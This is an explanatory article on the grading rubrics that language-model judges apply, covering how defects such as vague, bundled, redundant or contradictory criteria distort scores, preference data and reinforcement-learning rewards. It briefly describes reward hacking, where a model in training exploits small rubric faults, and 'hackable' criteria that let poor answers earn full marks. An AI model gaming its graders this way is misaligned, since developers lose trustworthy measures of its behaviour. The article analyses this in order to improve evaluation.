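# Defects in the grading rubrics given to language-model judges, and their effects on scores, preference data and training

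## How language models grade with rubrics, and where the scores go

A rubric is a set of written instructions for what to look for in a piece of work and how to score it. Examiners have long used rubrics to mark essays and other answers that have no single right form. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them for a similar reason. A conventional program can check a sum against the known total or run code against a set of tests, but it cannot judge whether advice about a headache was sensible. So developers write a rubric and prompt a second language model, the judge, to apply it.

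*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models as judges, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that uses rubrics to rank models, train them and let them check their own work. All of these uses depend on short pieces of ordinary prose. If a rubric is vague, leaves out something important, covers one quality twice or contradicts itself, the judge still returns a score that looks no different from a sound one.

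### One grading call

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "I take tablets for high blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The chatbot's developer wants to grade the reply using a rubric with five criteria: a good answer to a health question is accurate, clear, complete, concise and suitably cautious.

A program first assembles a prompt for the judge, containing the user's question, the chatbot's response, the rubric (or one criterion from it) and instructions on output format. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading toolkit whose default prompt is fairly typical. It gives the judge one criterion and one response, tells the judge not to let overall quality influence the verdict, and allows three verdicts: met, unmet and cannot assess. The judge must also explain its verdict in one or two sentences that cite the response, and put everything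 in JSON, a text format that programs can parse.

The judge then generates its text, and separate code extracts the verdict. In their 2023 prompts, Zheng and colleagues had the judge write its rating between double square brackets so that a simple search would find it. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 broke the required format in up to 3.8% of calls, while GPT-4 never did. When the code cannot find a verdict, the evaluation needs a rule for scoring the output. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, counts every unreadable output as an unmet criterion. This rule is in the software, so a person who read only the rubric would not see it.

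The last step, aggregation, combines the extracted verdicts into one score. How much combining is needed depends on the form of the rubric.

### Three forms of one rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three grading methods: direct rating on a numeric scale, pairwise comparison, and separate yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion. The five health criteria can be used with any of them.

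If the rubric is a scale, it might describe its levels with these score anchors: 5 = accurate, clear, complete, concise and suitably cautious; 3 = mostly accurate, but incomplete or hard to follow; 1 = inaccurate or unsafe. The judge returns one number, so the developer can't see whether or how it weighed accuracy against brevity. Many scales give the judge less guidance. The 2023 rating prompt of Zheng and colleagues listed six factors, including helpfulness, depth and creativity, and instructed the judge to give a number from 1 to 10, with no anchors. A developer can also request a separate 1–5 score for each of the five criteria, which Chen and colleagues call an analytic rubric, as opposed to a holistic one.

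In pairwise grading, the judge receives two responses and the same five criteria, and names the better response or declares a tie. The order of the responses can change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent result in only 65% of cases. To address this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the verdicts matched. Pairwise grading also requires many more comparisons as systems are added, since ten systems make 45 pairs.

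A weighted checklist turns each criterion into a yes-or-no question with a number of points. Take two replies to the ibuprofen question. Response A explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and can interfere with some of the tablets, suggests paracetamol, tells the user to check with a pharmacist, and repeats itself a good deal. Response B is two sentences long: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and paracetamol is usually the safer choice. A judge might return these verdicts:

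| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 | met | met |
| Clear | 1 | met | met |
| Complete | 2 | met | unmet |
| Concise | 1 | unmet | met |
| Suitably cautious | 2 | met | unmet |
| **Score** | **10** | **9/10 = 0.9** | **6/10 = 0.6** |

The aggregation rule is a weighted average. With $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

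$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Many checklists also subtract points for faults. Suppose the developer adds a sixth criterion, "recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet", with a weight of −3. If Response A meets it, its total drops from 9 to 6. The usual denominator is the sum of the positive weights alone, so the score becomes 0.6. Rao and Callison-Burch raise any score below 0 to 0 and lower any score above 1 to 1. Their prompt includes several lines explaining that meeting a criterion with a negative weight is bad. Gunjal and colleagues prevent this confusion by phrasing each pitfall as something the response avoids. Developers also use weights to keep good presentation from making up for dangerous advice. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, one safety criterion is worth +6 for a pass and −5 for a failure, while a formatting criterion is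 worth one point.

The scoring program also needs a rule for the verdict "cannot assess." Suppose the judge cannot tell whether a response is accurate but finds the other four criteria met. If the program drops the accuracy criterion, the response earns all 6 remaining points, a perfect score. If it treats the criterion as failed, the response scores 0.6. Rao and Callison-Burch offer both options, along with partial credit, and drop the criterion by default.

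A grading setup can combine a checklist with a scale. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge an entire checklist, with labels such as "essential" and "optional" in place of numbers, and having it return one rating from 1 to 10. Making a separate call for each criterion instead reduces the risk that a good impression on one point influences the verdict on the next, but it requires more calls. With five criteria and two judges, each response takes ten.

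HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the standard example of a checklist written by experts. Zheng and colleagues treat it as the benchmark most similar to *ClinConsensus*. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and one judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a response meets.

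### Where the scores go

Leaderboards, the most visible use of rubric scores, rank systems by their average score over all the questions in a benchmark. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three research agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 65 questions with 931 weighted criteria. The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, produced the same ranking, but the lead of Google's agent over OpenAI's was statistically significant only with Claude, so whether there was a clear winner depended on the judge. Some leaderboards adjust the scores before ranking systems. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases for clinicians, because response length can influence automated grading.

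For other purposes, a developer needs a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to release a model or whether an agent completed its task, and makes it by applying a cut-off to the score. With a cut-off of 0.7, Response A passes and Response B fails. In *ClinConsensus*, every case has 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a response that meets fewer than 10 scores zero. Zheng and colleagues chose 10 because physicians' answers met 10.19 criteria on average.

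Scores also become training data. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A pairwise verdict produces such a pair, and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that checklist totals can too, since a response scoring 0.9 is chosen over one scoring 0.6. UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, supplies pairs from GPT-4 ratings. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, DPO, that trains on pairs directly. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The pair records which response scored higher but not by how much, so a win by 0.3 and a win by 0.01 produce the same label.

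Reinforcement learning from a score doesn't require pairs of responses. The model in training writes responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others in its group. In the formula given in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

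Because of that division, a small difference in scores can produce a stronger training signal than a large one. If four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the best one gets a signal of about +1.4. If they score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the best one gets about +1.7, even though the only difference is that the judge found it concise, which is worth one point out of ten and is the least important criterion in the rubric. The signal is just as strong if that verdict was a mistake or if "concise" had no definite meaning. When all four responses score the same, there is no signal. Training can therefore magnify small faults in a rubric, and a model may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

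### Three sources of error

When a score looks wrong, the fault may lie in the rubric, in the judge or in random variation between runs. Separating them takes controlled comparisons:

- Repeat the same call, with the same rubric, judge and response. Any difference is random variation.
- Change the judge and keep the rubric and the responses. Differences beyond random variation come from the judges.
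- Change the rubric and keep the judge and the responses. Differences beyond random variation come from the rubric.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, ran all three on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. When grading was repeated, 73% of grades were identical, and a judge's grades for one answer had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among six configurations of two mid-priced models, the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in scores, while differences between answers explained 95.6%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same grades.

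Cutting the rubric had a large effect only when the official answer was removed. On 12 of the questions, Lin first removed the criteria and levels but kept the official answer. Reliability was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric, as measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers). When Lin also removed the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

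These are exam questions, many with an official answer, so the judges probably look better here than they would on questions without one, such as requests for advice about headaches. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three judges the same six criteria for 80 chatbot conversations, and the judges matched the reference labels 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% of the time. The 19.4% was from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, whereas all of Lin's judges were capable ones. How much the choice of judge matters depends on which judges are compared and how much the rubric leaves for them to work out.

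The sources of error therefore interact. In Lin's experiment, removing the official answer from the rubric moved the judges' marks away from those given with the full rubric, and the marks of judges set to reason less moved further. A researcher who looked only at the grades given without the answer would see that the judges differed in quality, but not that the missing answer had brought out the difference. So disagreement between judges who share a rubric may still come from a defect in the rubric, and researchers have to change the rubric to find out.

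An experiment can also easily change two things at once. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on rubric scores and saw its average score on validation prompts rise by 0.039. As a check, they generated fresh responses and graded them with a different judge, and the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. They note that this check cannot show whether the new judge or the new responses accounted for the smaller gain. Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, argue more broadly that training results and agreement with human preferences each depend on both the quality of the rubric and the behaviour of the judge. They instead had experts read rubrics and catalogue the failures.

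### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement between two judges, or between a judge and a person, is the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict. This percentage is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers.

Say two raters grade 100 answers. Both pass 70, both fail 15, and they split on the other 15: the first rater alone passes 8, the second alone passes 7. Raw agreement is 85%. The first rater passed 78 answers in all and the second 77. If each had handed out that many passes at random, both would have passed an answer with probability 0.78 × 0.77 = 0.60, and both would have failed it with probability 0.22 × 0.23 = 0.05. Chance alone would give agreement of about 0.65. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining distance that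 the raters actually covered:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can be used with more than two raters and with missing grades. Here it is also 0.57.

The pass rates in the example are realistic. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report that physicians who graded HealthBench responses marked criteria as met 77% of the time. In the same paper, three language models sorted HealthBench criteria by type with an observed agreement of 0.80. Their expected agreement was 0.65, so their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.43. The two judges who graded the research agents for Rao and Callison-Burch agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.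 The experts who labelled faulty rubrics for Qi and colleagues agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64.

Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the raters. If the raters in the example still split on 15 answers but both pass 43 and both fail 42, raw agreement stays at 85%, chance agreement drops to 0.50, and kappa rises to 0.70. The intraclass correlation behaves similarly. Lin found a value of 0.466 on six questions whose source had no published marking criteria, against 0.94 or more on the rest. The judges' marks were no further apart on those six than on most of the other questions. But the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark, so there was little real difference between answers to measure.

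These figures don't show that the raters are right, since raters can agree on a wrong score. Lin checked for this by adding two constructed answer sheets to the real ones, one blank and one with the official answers. The blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the sheet of official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

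## Defects found by reading rubrics

Qi and colleagues had experts read 85 rubrics and turned their complaints into a list of eight defects, which they call RIFT (Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy). Experts wrote the rubrics from AdvancedIF, which tests whether models follow complex instructions, and ResearchRubrics, which tests research agents. Language models wrote the rubrics from WildChecklists, OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics. AutoRubrics is a different project from Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit.

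Three experts each read every rubric, for a total of 255 annotations, and worked in four rounds. In the first round, they wrote down what they thought was wrong without a list of defects to work from. GPT-5.2 sorted these critiques into candidate defects, and the experts revised its proposals. In each later round, they applied the current list to a new batch of rubrics, noted any faults it did not cover, and revised the list. They stopped when they found no new defects in new rubrics.

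The length of the list depends partly on the method. GPT-5.2 had instructions to aim for seven to ten defects, to merge two whenever it was in doubt, and to keep them distinct enough that a person could tell any two apart in under 30 seconds. A later version of RIFT, based on the same 85 rubrics, has nine defects. It splits one of the original eight in two, drops another, and adds "miscalibrated weighting", meaning that a criterion's points are out of proportion to its importance. So eight is a convenient number for annotators, and other experts could reasonably have divided the same complaints differently.

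### The eight defects

Qi and colleagues sort the defects into three groups. Reliability failures (subjective, non-atomic and ungrounded criteria) make graders give inconsistent results. With content validity failures (misaligned or rigid criteria, and missing ones), the rubric measures something other than what the user's prompt calls for. Consequential validity failures (hackable, low-signal and redundant rubrics) make the scores less useful even if every criterion is well defined. Here is how each might look in a rubric for the question about ibuprofen and high blood pressure:

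| Defect | Faulty | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "Is suitably cautious" | "Tells the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen" |
| Non-atomic | "Is accurate, clear, complete, concise and suitably cautious" (10 points) | Five criteria, each with its own points |
| Ungrounded | "Recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet" (−3 points) | "Recommends more than 1,200 mg of ibuprofen in 24 hours" (−3 points) |
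| Misaligned or rigid | "Explains how ibuprofen interacts with ACE inhibitors" (one type of blood-pressure tablet, which the user never mentioned) | "Says that ibuprofen can interfere with some blood-pressure tablets" |
| Missing criteria | A rubric with only two criteria, "clear" and "concise" | The same rubric plus "Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" |
| Hackable | "Lists at least ten side effects" (10 points) | "Explains one way in which ibuprofen is risky for people with high blood pressure" |
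| Low signal | "Mentions ibuprofen", as the only criterion | "Suggests a painkiller that is usually safer with high blood pressure, such as paracetamol" |
| Redundant | "Is clear" (1 point) and "Is easy to understand" (1 point) | One of the two |

The annotators' instructions include rules for telling similar defects apart. A word like "cautious" makes a criterion subjective only if the rubric makes no real attempt to explain it. One good example of sufficient caution counts as an explanation, even if borderline cases remain. A clearly worded criterion can still be impossible to check. For a set of 30 invoices, "Totals are correct" is clear, but it is ungrounded if the judge doesn't have the right totals and has to work them out. Lin created this defect deliberately by removing the official answers from exam rubrics.

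The label "misaligned or rigid" covers two faults. A criterion may grade the wrong thing, as when a rubric for a haiku awards points for academic citations, or it may accept only one of several good methods, such as using a particular Python library. A strict criterion is not defective if it enforces something the user asked for.

The label "missing criteria" applies only when nothing in the rubric covers a requirement, even vaguely. Vague coverage counts as subjective instead. The original five-criterion health rubric therefore does not get the "missing criteria" label, because "complete" could mean almost anything the user needed to know.

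To test for redundancy, the annotator considers whether removing a criterion would change only the points and not what the rubric evaluates. A criterion can depend on another without being redundant. For example, a file must be valid JSON before it can have the right keys, but these are separate checks. To test for hackability, the annotator considers whether a poor answer could easily get full marks.

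One rubric can have several defects, so the experts assigned every label that applied. Under the rules for "misaligned or rigid", annotators are supposed to label rubrics with conflicting criteria "Self-Contradictory" instead, but the final list has no such label.

### An older list, for schools

Similar complaints about school rubrics are decades old. In *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), published by the educators' association ASCD, the UCLA education professor James Popham listed four common flaws, including criteria so general that teachers could learn from them only that "really good student responses to the task are, well, really good." Qi and colleagues' experts would probably have called these criteria subjective. Other rubrics were too long and detailed for busy teachers to use. Teachers also confused the test with the skill it measured, so their students did well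 on one test but poorly on another of the same skill.

The remaining flaw was criteria that fit only one task, such as a question about the materials in a vacuum flask. Popham accepted that these helped scorers agree, but thought them useless for teaching. He recommended choosing teaching value over scorer agreement when a rubric could not provide both.

By that standard, most of the corrected criteria in the table are worse than the faulty ones. Learning to mention ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure doesn't teach a student how to answer the next question. Whether a task-specific criterion is a defect depends on whether the rubric is meant to score work or to teach, and a rubric whose scores are used to train a model has to do both.

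### How far the experts agreed, and what they found

The experts' agreement figures given earlier, 87% with a mean kappa of 0.64, come from the final round. (The eight separate kappas average slightly more, 0.68.) The experts agreed most on low signal (kappa 0.86) and least on non-atomic criteria (0.54). They also split relatively often over misaligned or rigid criteria, because they had different thresholds for excessive strictness. All these figures come from ten rubrics, so if the three experts split over one rubric, agreement on that defect drops by nearly seven percentage points.

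Qi and colleagues also compared human-written rubrics with machine-written ones:

| Defect | Human-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | 47% | 37% |
| Hackable | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant | 26% | 23% |

Machine-written rubrics tended to be broad and vague, while human-written ones were precise but sometimes too demanding. The unrounded percentages imply samples of just 19 human-written and 30 machine-written rubrics, so "53%" is 10 out of 19. The differences in subjective wording and rigidity are probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences in missing and redundant criteria amount to only a few rubrics. Even the large differences may reflect the projects the rubrics came from more than who wrote them, since the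 human-written ones came from two benchmarks whose tasks differed from the rest.

The recommendation is to let models draft rubrics for breadth and have experts correct them. All seven authors are affiliated with Snorkel AI, which sells expert-made data and evaluation services, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion. That doesn't invalidate it, but it makes independent comparisons more valuable.

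### Rubrics that models write themselves

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the judge the same and changed only the source of the rubric. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. The judge applied either a rubric it had written itself or one that human annotators had written from the user's instructions alone. Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the preferred response about 58% of the time, and human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 27 percentage points.

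The models' rubrics covered users' explicit requests but often left out implied ones. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest stops even if the request doesn't mention them. In the RIFT table, missing criteria are slightly more common in human-written rubrics, which seems to conflict with this finding. But that difference is small, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult cases, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Their human rubrics were also unusually careful, since two annotators drafted each one independently before a senior reviewer merged the drafts. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) likewise found that models' rubrics matched human ones poorly on two benchmarks, and that showing a model the rubrics from related questions helped.

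*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used the GER-Eval framework to examine whether models can apply their own criteria consistently. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, each wrote five to eight criteria for each of four tasks and then scored texts with them. The tasks were open-ended conversation, answers to user requests, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers. For answers to user requests, at least 67% of each model's distinct criteria matched one that human raters had used. For news summaries, the figure ranged from 20% to 80%.

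Siro and colleagues measured consistency by having each model score the same texts twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. Averaged over all models and tasks, the two sets of scores agreed 69% of the time when models used their own criteria and 71% of the time when they used human-written ones. This offers little support for the researchers' conclusion that models understand their own criteria better than human ones.

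All five models also scored texts using criteria that one of them had written. When they scored conversations with Llama's criteria, the intraclass correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the criterion. On biomedical summaries it was never above 0.19, and for "clarity" it was slightly below zero. GPT-4o's criteria also gave much higher correlations on conversations than on biomedical summaries.

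Llama's criteria transferred well for conversations, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding from these results that developers should not write a rubric with one model and apply it with others. It is also unclear whether the rubrics caused the poor results on the biomedical task. Even with human-written rubrics, the models' scores for those summaries correlated with human scores at only −0.09 to 0.30. The models, which are now old, may have known too little biomedicine to grade well with anyone's criteria. The summaries may also have been too similar in quality for a high intraclass correlation, as the answers to six of Lin's exam questions were.

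### Testing the list

Qi and colleagues tested whether rubrics with more of the eight defects produce worse verdicts, using OpenRubrics and AutoRubrics, where they could compare a judge's preference with a human one. Rubrics had 3.66 defects on average when the two disagreed and 3.15 when they agreed. The correlation between the number of defects and disagreement was 0.162, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0021) but is weak. The number of defects accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether judge and human agree. The correlation also doesn't show that the defects caused the disagreements. A complicated request could lead to both, because it is harder to write a rubric for and harder to judge.

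A simple count of defects may be a poor test, since it gives a duplicate criterion about clarity the same weight as a missing criterion about drug safety. Still, a developer who knows only that one rubric has four defects and another has three can say very little about which will give better verdicts.

Experts are expensive, so Qi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 look for the defects in 50 rubrics that experts had labelled. They measured its success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of its flags that were right) and recall (the share of real defects it flagged). GPT-5.2 scored highest on subjective wording, at 0.86, and lowest on hackability, at 0, because it correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics.

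The results for subjective wording and hackability are less informative than they look. Subjective wording was so common that, at the rates in the table above, a program that flagged every rubric would score about 0.85. Hackability was so rare that there were probably only about four cases to find. GPT-5.2 beat flagging every rubric by the most on redundant criteria (0.64 against 0.39) and misaligned or rigid ones (0.75 against 0.54), and by less on low-signal and missing criteria. It did no better on bundled criteria and worse on ungrounded ones.

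Qi and colleagues also tried three indirect signs of a defective rubric: disagreement among four judges, disagreement between weaker judges and GPT-5.2, and variation in the scores of four responses to the same prompt. Each had an F1 between 0.27 and 0.40 on hackability, where GPT-5.2 had failed. But for every method and defect, they picked the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test rubrics, which inflates the results.

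In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) ran the RIFT prompt on HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written and checked by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6% as non-atomic, but other models did not reproduce these rates. Across five models, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of hackable rubrics from 1.6% to 41.9%. The models agreed little on which items were defective, with average kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 depending on the defect. They agreed well when they used the criteria to grade responses, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

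So models can agree on what a criterion requires but disagree on whether it is a good criterion. Dixit and Hosseini also report that at least three of the five models flagged 55.9% of criteria as misaligned or rigid and 11.3% as non-atomic. A majority vote reduces the effect of differences between models, but it does not show that a physician would agree, and no human labelled these criteria for defects.

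The later version of RIFT needs no human labels because it plants known defects in rubrics. The researchers took 60 human-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks and damaged half the criteria in each, one type of defect at a time. They computed 17 statistics for each rubric, such as how essential its criteria seemed to the task and how much they overlapped. A simple classifier using these statistics identified the planted defect 75% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a strong language model that only read the rubric and 12.5% for guessing.

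Planted defects are probably easier to spot than natural ones, which also tend to occur several at a time. The experiment also showed a risk in automating this kind of reading. Merging pairs of criteria raised the average relevance of the rubric's criteria, because a merged criterion relates to more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics for high average relevance would therefore end up with more bundled criteria.

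The same work found that close reading of the criteria can miss bad weights. Of 48 undamaged rubrics in which a five-member panel rated some criteria as more essential than others, ten tended to give more points to the less essential ones. When the researchers deliberately shifted points toward less essential criteria without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 statistics did not respond.

### From a flagged criterion to a changed score

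Reading a rubric, however carefully, cannot show whether a defect changes any score. Every judge may read a vague phrase like "suitably cautious" as the rubric's author meant it, or none of the responses may contain the error that a missing criterion would have caught. Finding out requires grading the same responses with both the faulty rubric and a corrected one.

Dixit and Hosseini did this for bundled criteria. Suppose a four-point criterion requires a response to mention at least one of two facts: that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and that it can interfere with some blood-pressure tablets. Response B, the two-sentence reply from the earlier example, mentions only the first and gets all four points. If the developer splits the criterion into two worth two points each, Response B gets only two points. If the original criterion had required both facts, Response B would have scored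 zero before the split and two after it. Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one of" criteria and raise them for "all of" criteria, whereas a judge that had become more lenient would raise both.

As predicted, in the HealthBench Professional conversations with a split criterion, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the average score by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100, depending on which models answered and graded, and splitting "all of" criteria raised it by 18.9 points. Over the whole benchmark, the effects partly cancelled out. Six models' scores fell by 0.6 to 2.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same under both graders that scored all six.

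On MentalHealthBench, a similar benchmark for mental-health conversations, most scores rose slightly. More than half of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties, and when a penalty is split, a response with one fault loses only part of the points.

These changes show that bundling affects scores, but not that the bundled scores were wrong. If one good warning is enough to keep the user safe, Response B deserves its four points, and splitting the criterion makes the rubric worse. Dixit and Hosseini leave that decision to clinicians. They did not test the other seven defects in this way.

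## What a rubric leaves undecided

Comparing the scores from two versions of a rubric takes a lot of grading, but some effects follow from the rubric's form, so a developer can calculate them beforehand with simple arithmetic. These include the effects of contradictory criteria, which have no label among RIFT's eight defects. The calculations here assume a judge that applies every criterion correctly, so any remaining errors come from the rubric.

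### Criteria that favour different responses

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A names two options, walking and the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B is a short recommendation of one option. The rubric has four yes-or-no criteria and does not say how much each one counts, so both of these weightings are consistent with it:

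| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | unmet | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | unmet | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | unmet | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | unmet | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Winner** | | | **A, 0.70 to 0.30** | **B, 0.70 to 0.30** |

The rubric therefore does not determine a winner, and a judge can name one only by adding a priority that the rubric doesn't contain. If the judge doesn't state that priority, the result is what Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion."

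The same check works for any pair of responses. Let $W$ be the set of permitted weightings, meaning every set of weights that is consistent with the rubric and adds up to 1. For each criterion $j$, let $x_j$ be +1 if only A meets it, −1 if only B meets it, and 0 if they are level. A's lead over B is then $\sum_j w_j x_j$, and its possible values run from

$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_j w_j x_j \quad \text{to} \quad \max_{w \in W} \sum_j w_j x_j$$

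If the whole interval is above zero, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if it is all below zero, B does. Otherwise the rubric does not determine the winner, as with the campus answers, where the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40.

The criteria also conflict over the two ibuprofen replies. Response A is more complete and cautious, Response B is more concise, and they are otherwise equal. Response A won because completeness and caution were worth two points each on the checklist and concision only one. Without those weights, a developer who valued concision more than completeness and caution combined could prefer Response B and still be following the rubric.

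A rubric can sometimes settle such a case without exact weights. If it said only "concision matters least", completeness would at least cancel out concision, and caution would put Response A ahead. Under a looser rule, that no criterion may count more than twice as much as another, Response A could not lose, but the two replies would tie if concision counted twice as much as either completeness or caution.

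If one response is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one, it wins under any set of positive weights. This is called Pareto dominance. As rubrics grow, dominance accounts for a smaller share of the possible outcomes. With five yes-or-no criteria, each of which can favor response A, favor response B or be level, there are $3^5 = 243$ possible patterns. Each response dominates in 31 of them, and one is level throughout. The other 180, or 74%, are conflicts, in which each response is better on at least one criterion. With ten criteria, the share of conflicts is 97%. Real responses conflict less often, because a response that is better in one way tends to be better in others. Still, splitting a bundled criterion into separate ones can turn a clear win into a conflict, and the winner then depends on the weights.

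### Counting one quality twice

Overlapping criteria can change which answer wins by counting the same quality more than once. If a rubric gives one point each for "accurate" and "clear", an accurate but unclear answer to a medical question ties with a clear but wrong one. If the developer adds a point for "readable", the wrong answer wins by 2 to 1. The extra criterion cuts accuracy's share of the points from a half to a third, although nobody has decided that clarity matters more than accuracy.

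When criteria have equal weights, a quality counts for more if more criteria measure it, even if those criteria don't overlap. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and another gets it wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins. Averaging several metrics has the same effect. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry out financial tasks, averages nine metrics, and the six judged by language models carry two thirds of the weight.

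Some developers keep near-duplicate criteria on purpose. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a system that generates criteria from several roles and deletes only exact repeats. It argues that independent agreement between roles can be a sign that a criterion is important, and that asking a language model to merge similar criteria could introduce new bias. The argument from agreement is less convincing because the paper also reports that models sometimes write identical criteria within a single role's rubric. A developer who wants clarity to count double can give one criterion two points, which is easier for readers to notice than a near-duplicate.

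*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removes redundant criteria and adjusts the weights so that highly correlated ones don't count too much. Yang and colleagues instead have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, in both orders, and say which matters more for the user's request. Their method then looks for weights that give each preferred criterion a fixed multiple of the other's weight. If the multiple is 2, and the model considers accuracy more important than "clear" and "readable" but those two equally important, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. An answer that is only accurate then ties with one that is only clear and readable. The higher weight on accuracy offsets the duplicate criterion, but clarity is still counted twice.

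### Criteria that no response can meet together

In the campus example, a third answer could have earned full marks. "Walking is free, but take the bus" names two options, mentions cost, selects one and uses seven words. The criteria conflicted only for the two answers being compared, whereas if criteria contradict each other, no response can earn full marks.

Suppose a ten-point health rubric gives three points for "recommends a specific painkiller" and two for "does not recommend a specific medicine." A response that recommends a painkiller can score at most 0.8, and any other response can score at most 0.7. If the passing score is 0.85, no response can pass. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the test was difficult.

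The contradiction is harder to see in rankings. Every response gets at least two points from this pair of criteria, so the pair affects rankings like a single criterion worth one point for recommending a painkiller. If both criteria were worth the same, they would add the same amount to every score and have no effect on the ranking.

Some contradictions appear only with certain requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for them in OpenAI's model spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a trade-off between two values, then had three language models judge whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with the spec. The judges found fault with all five responses in 1.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of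 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models' responses differed widely. Some of the latter involved requests that were risky but might have had a legitimate research purpose, so helping broke a safety principle and refusing broke the principle "assume best intentions."

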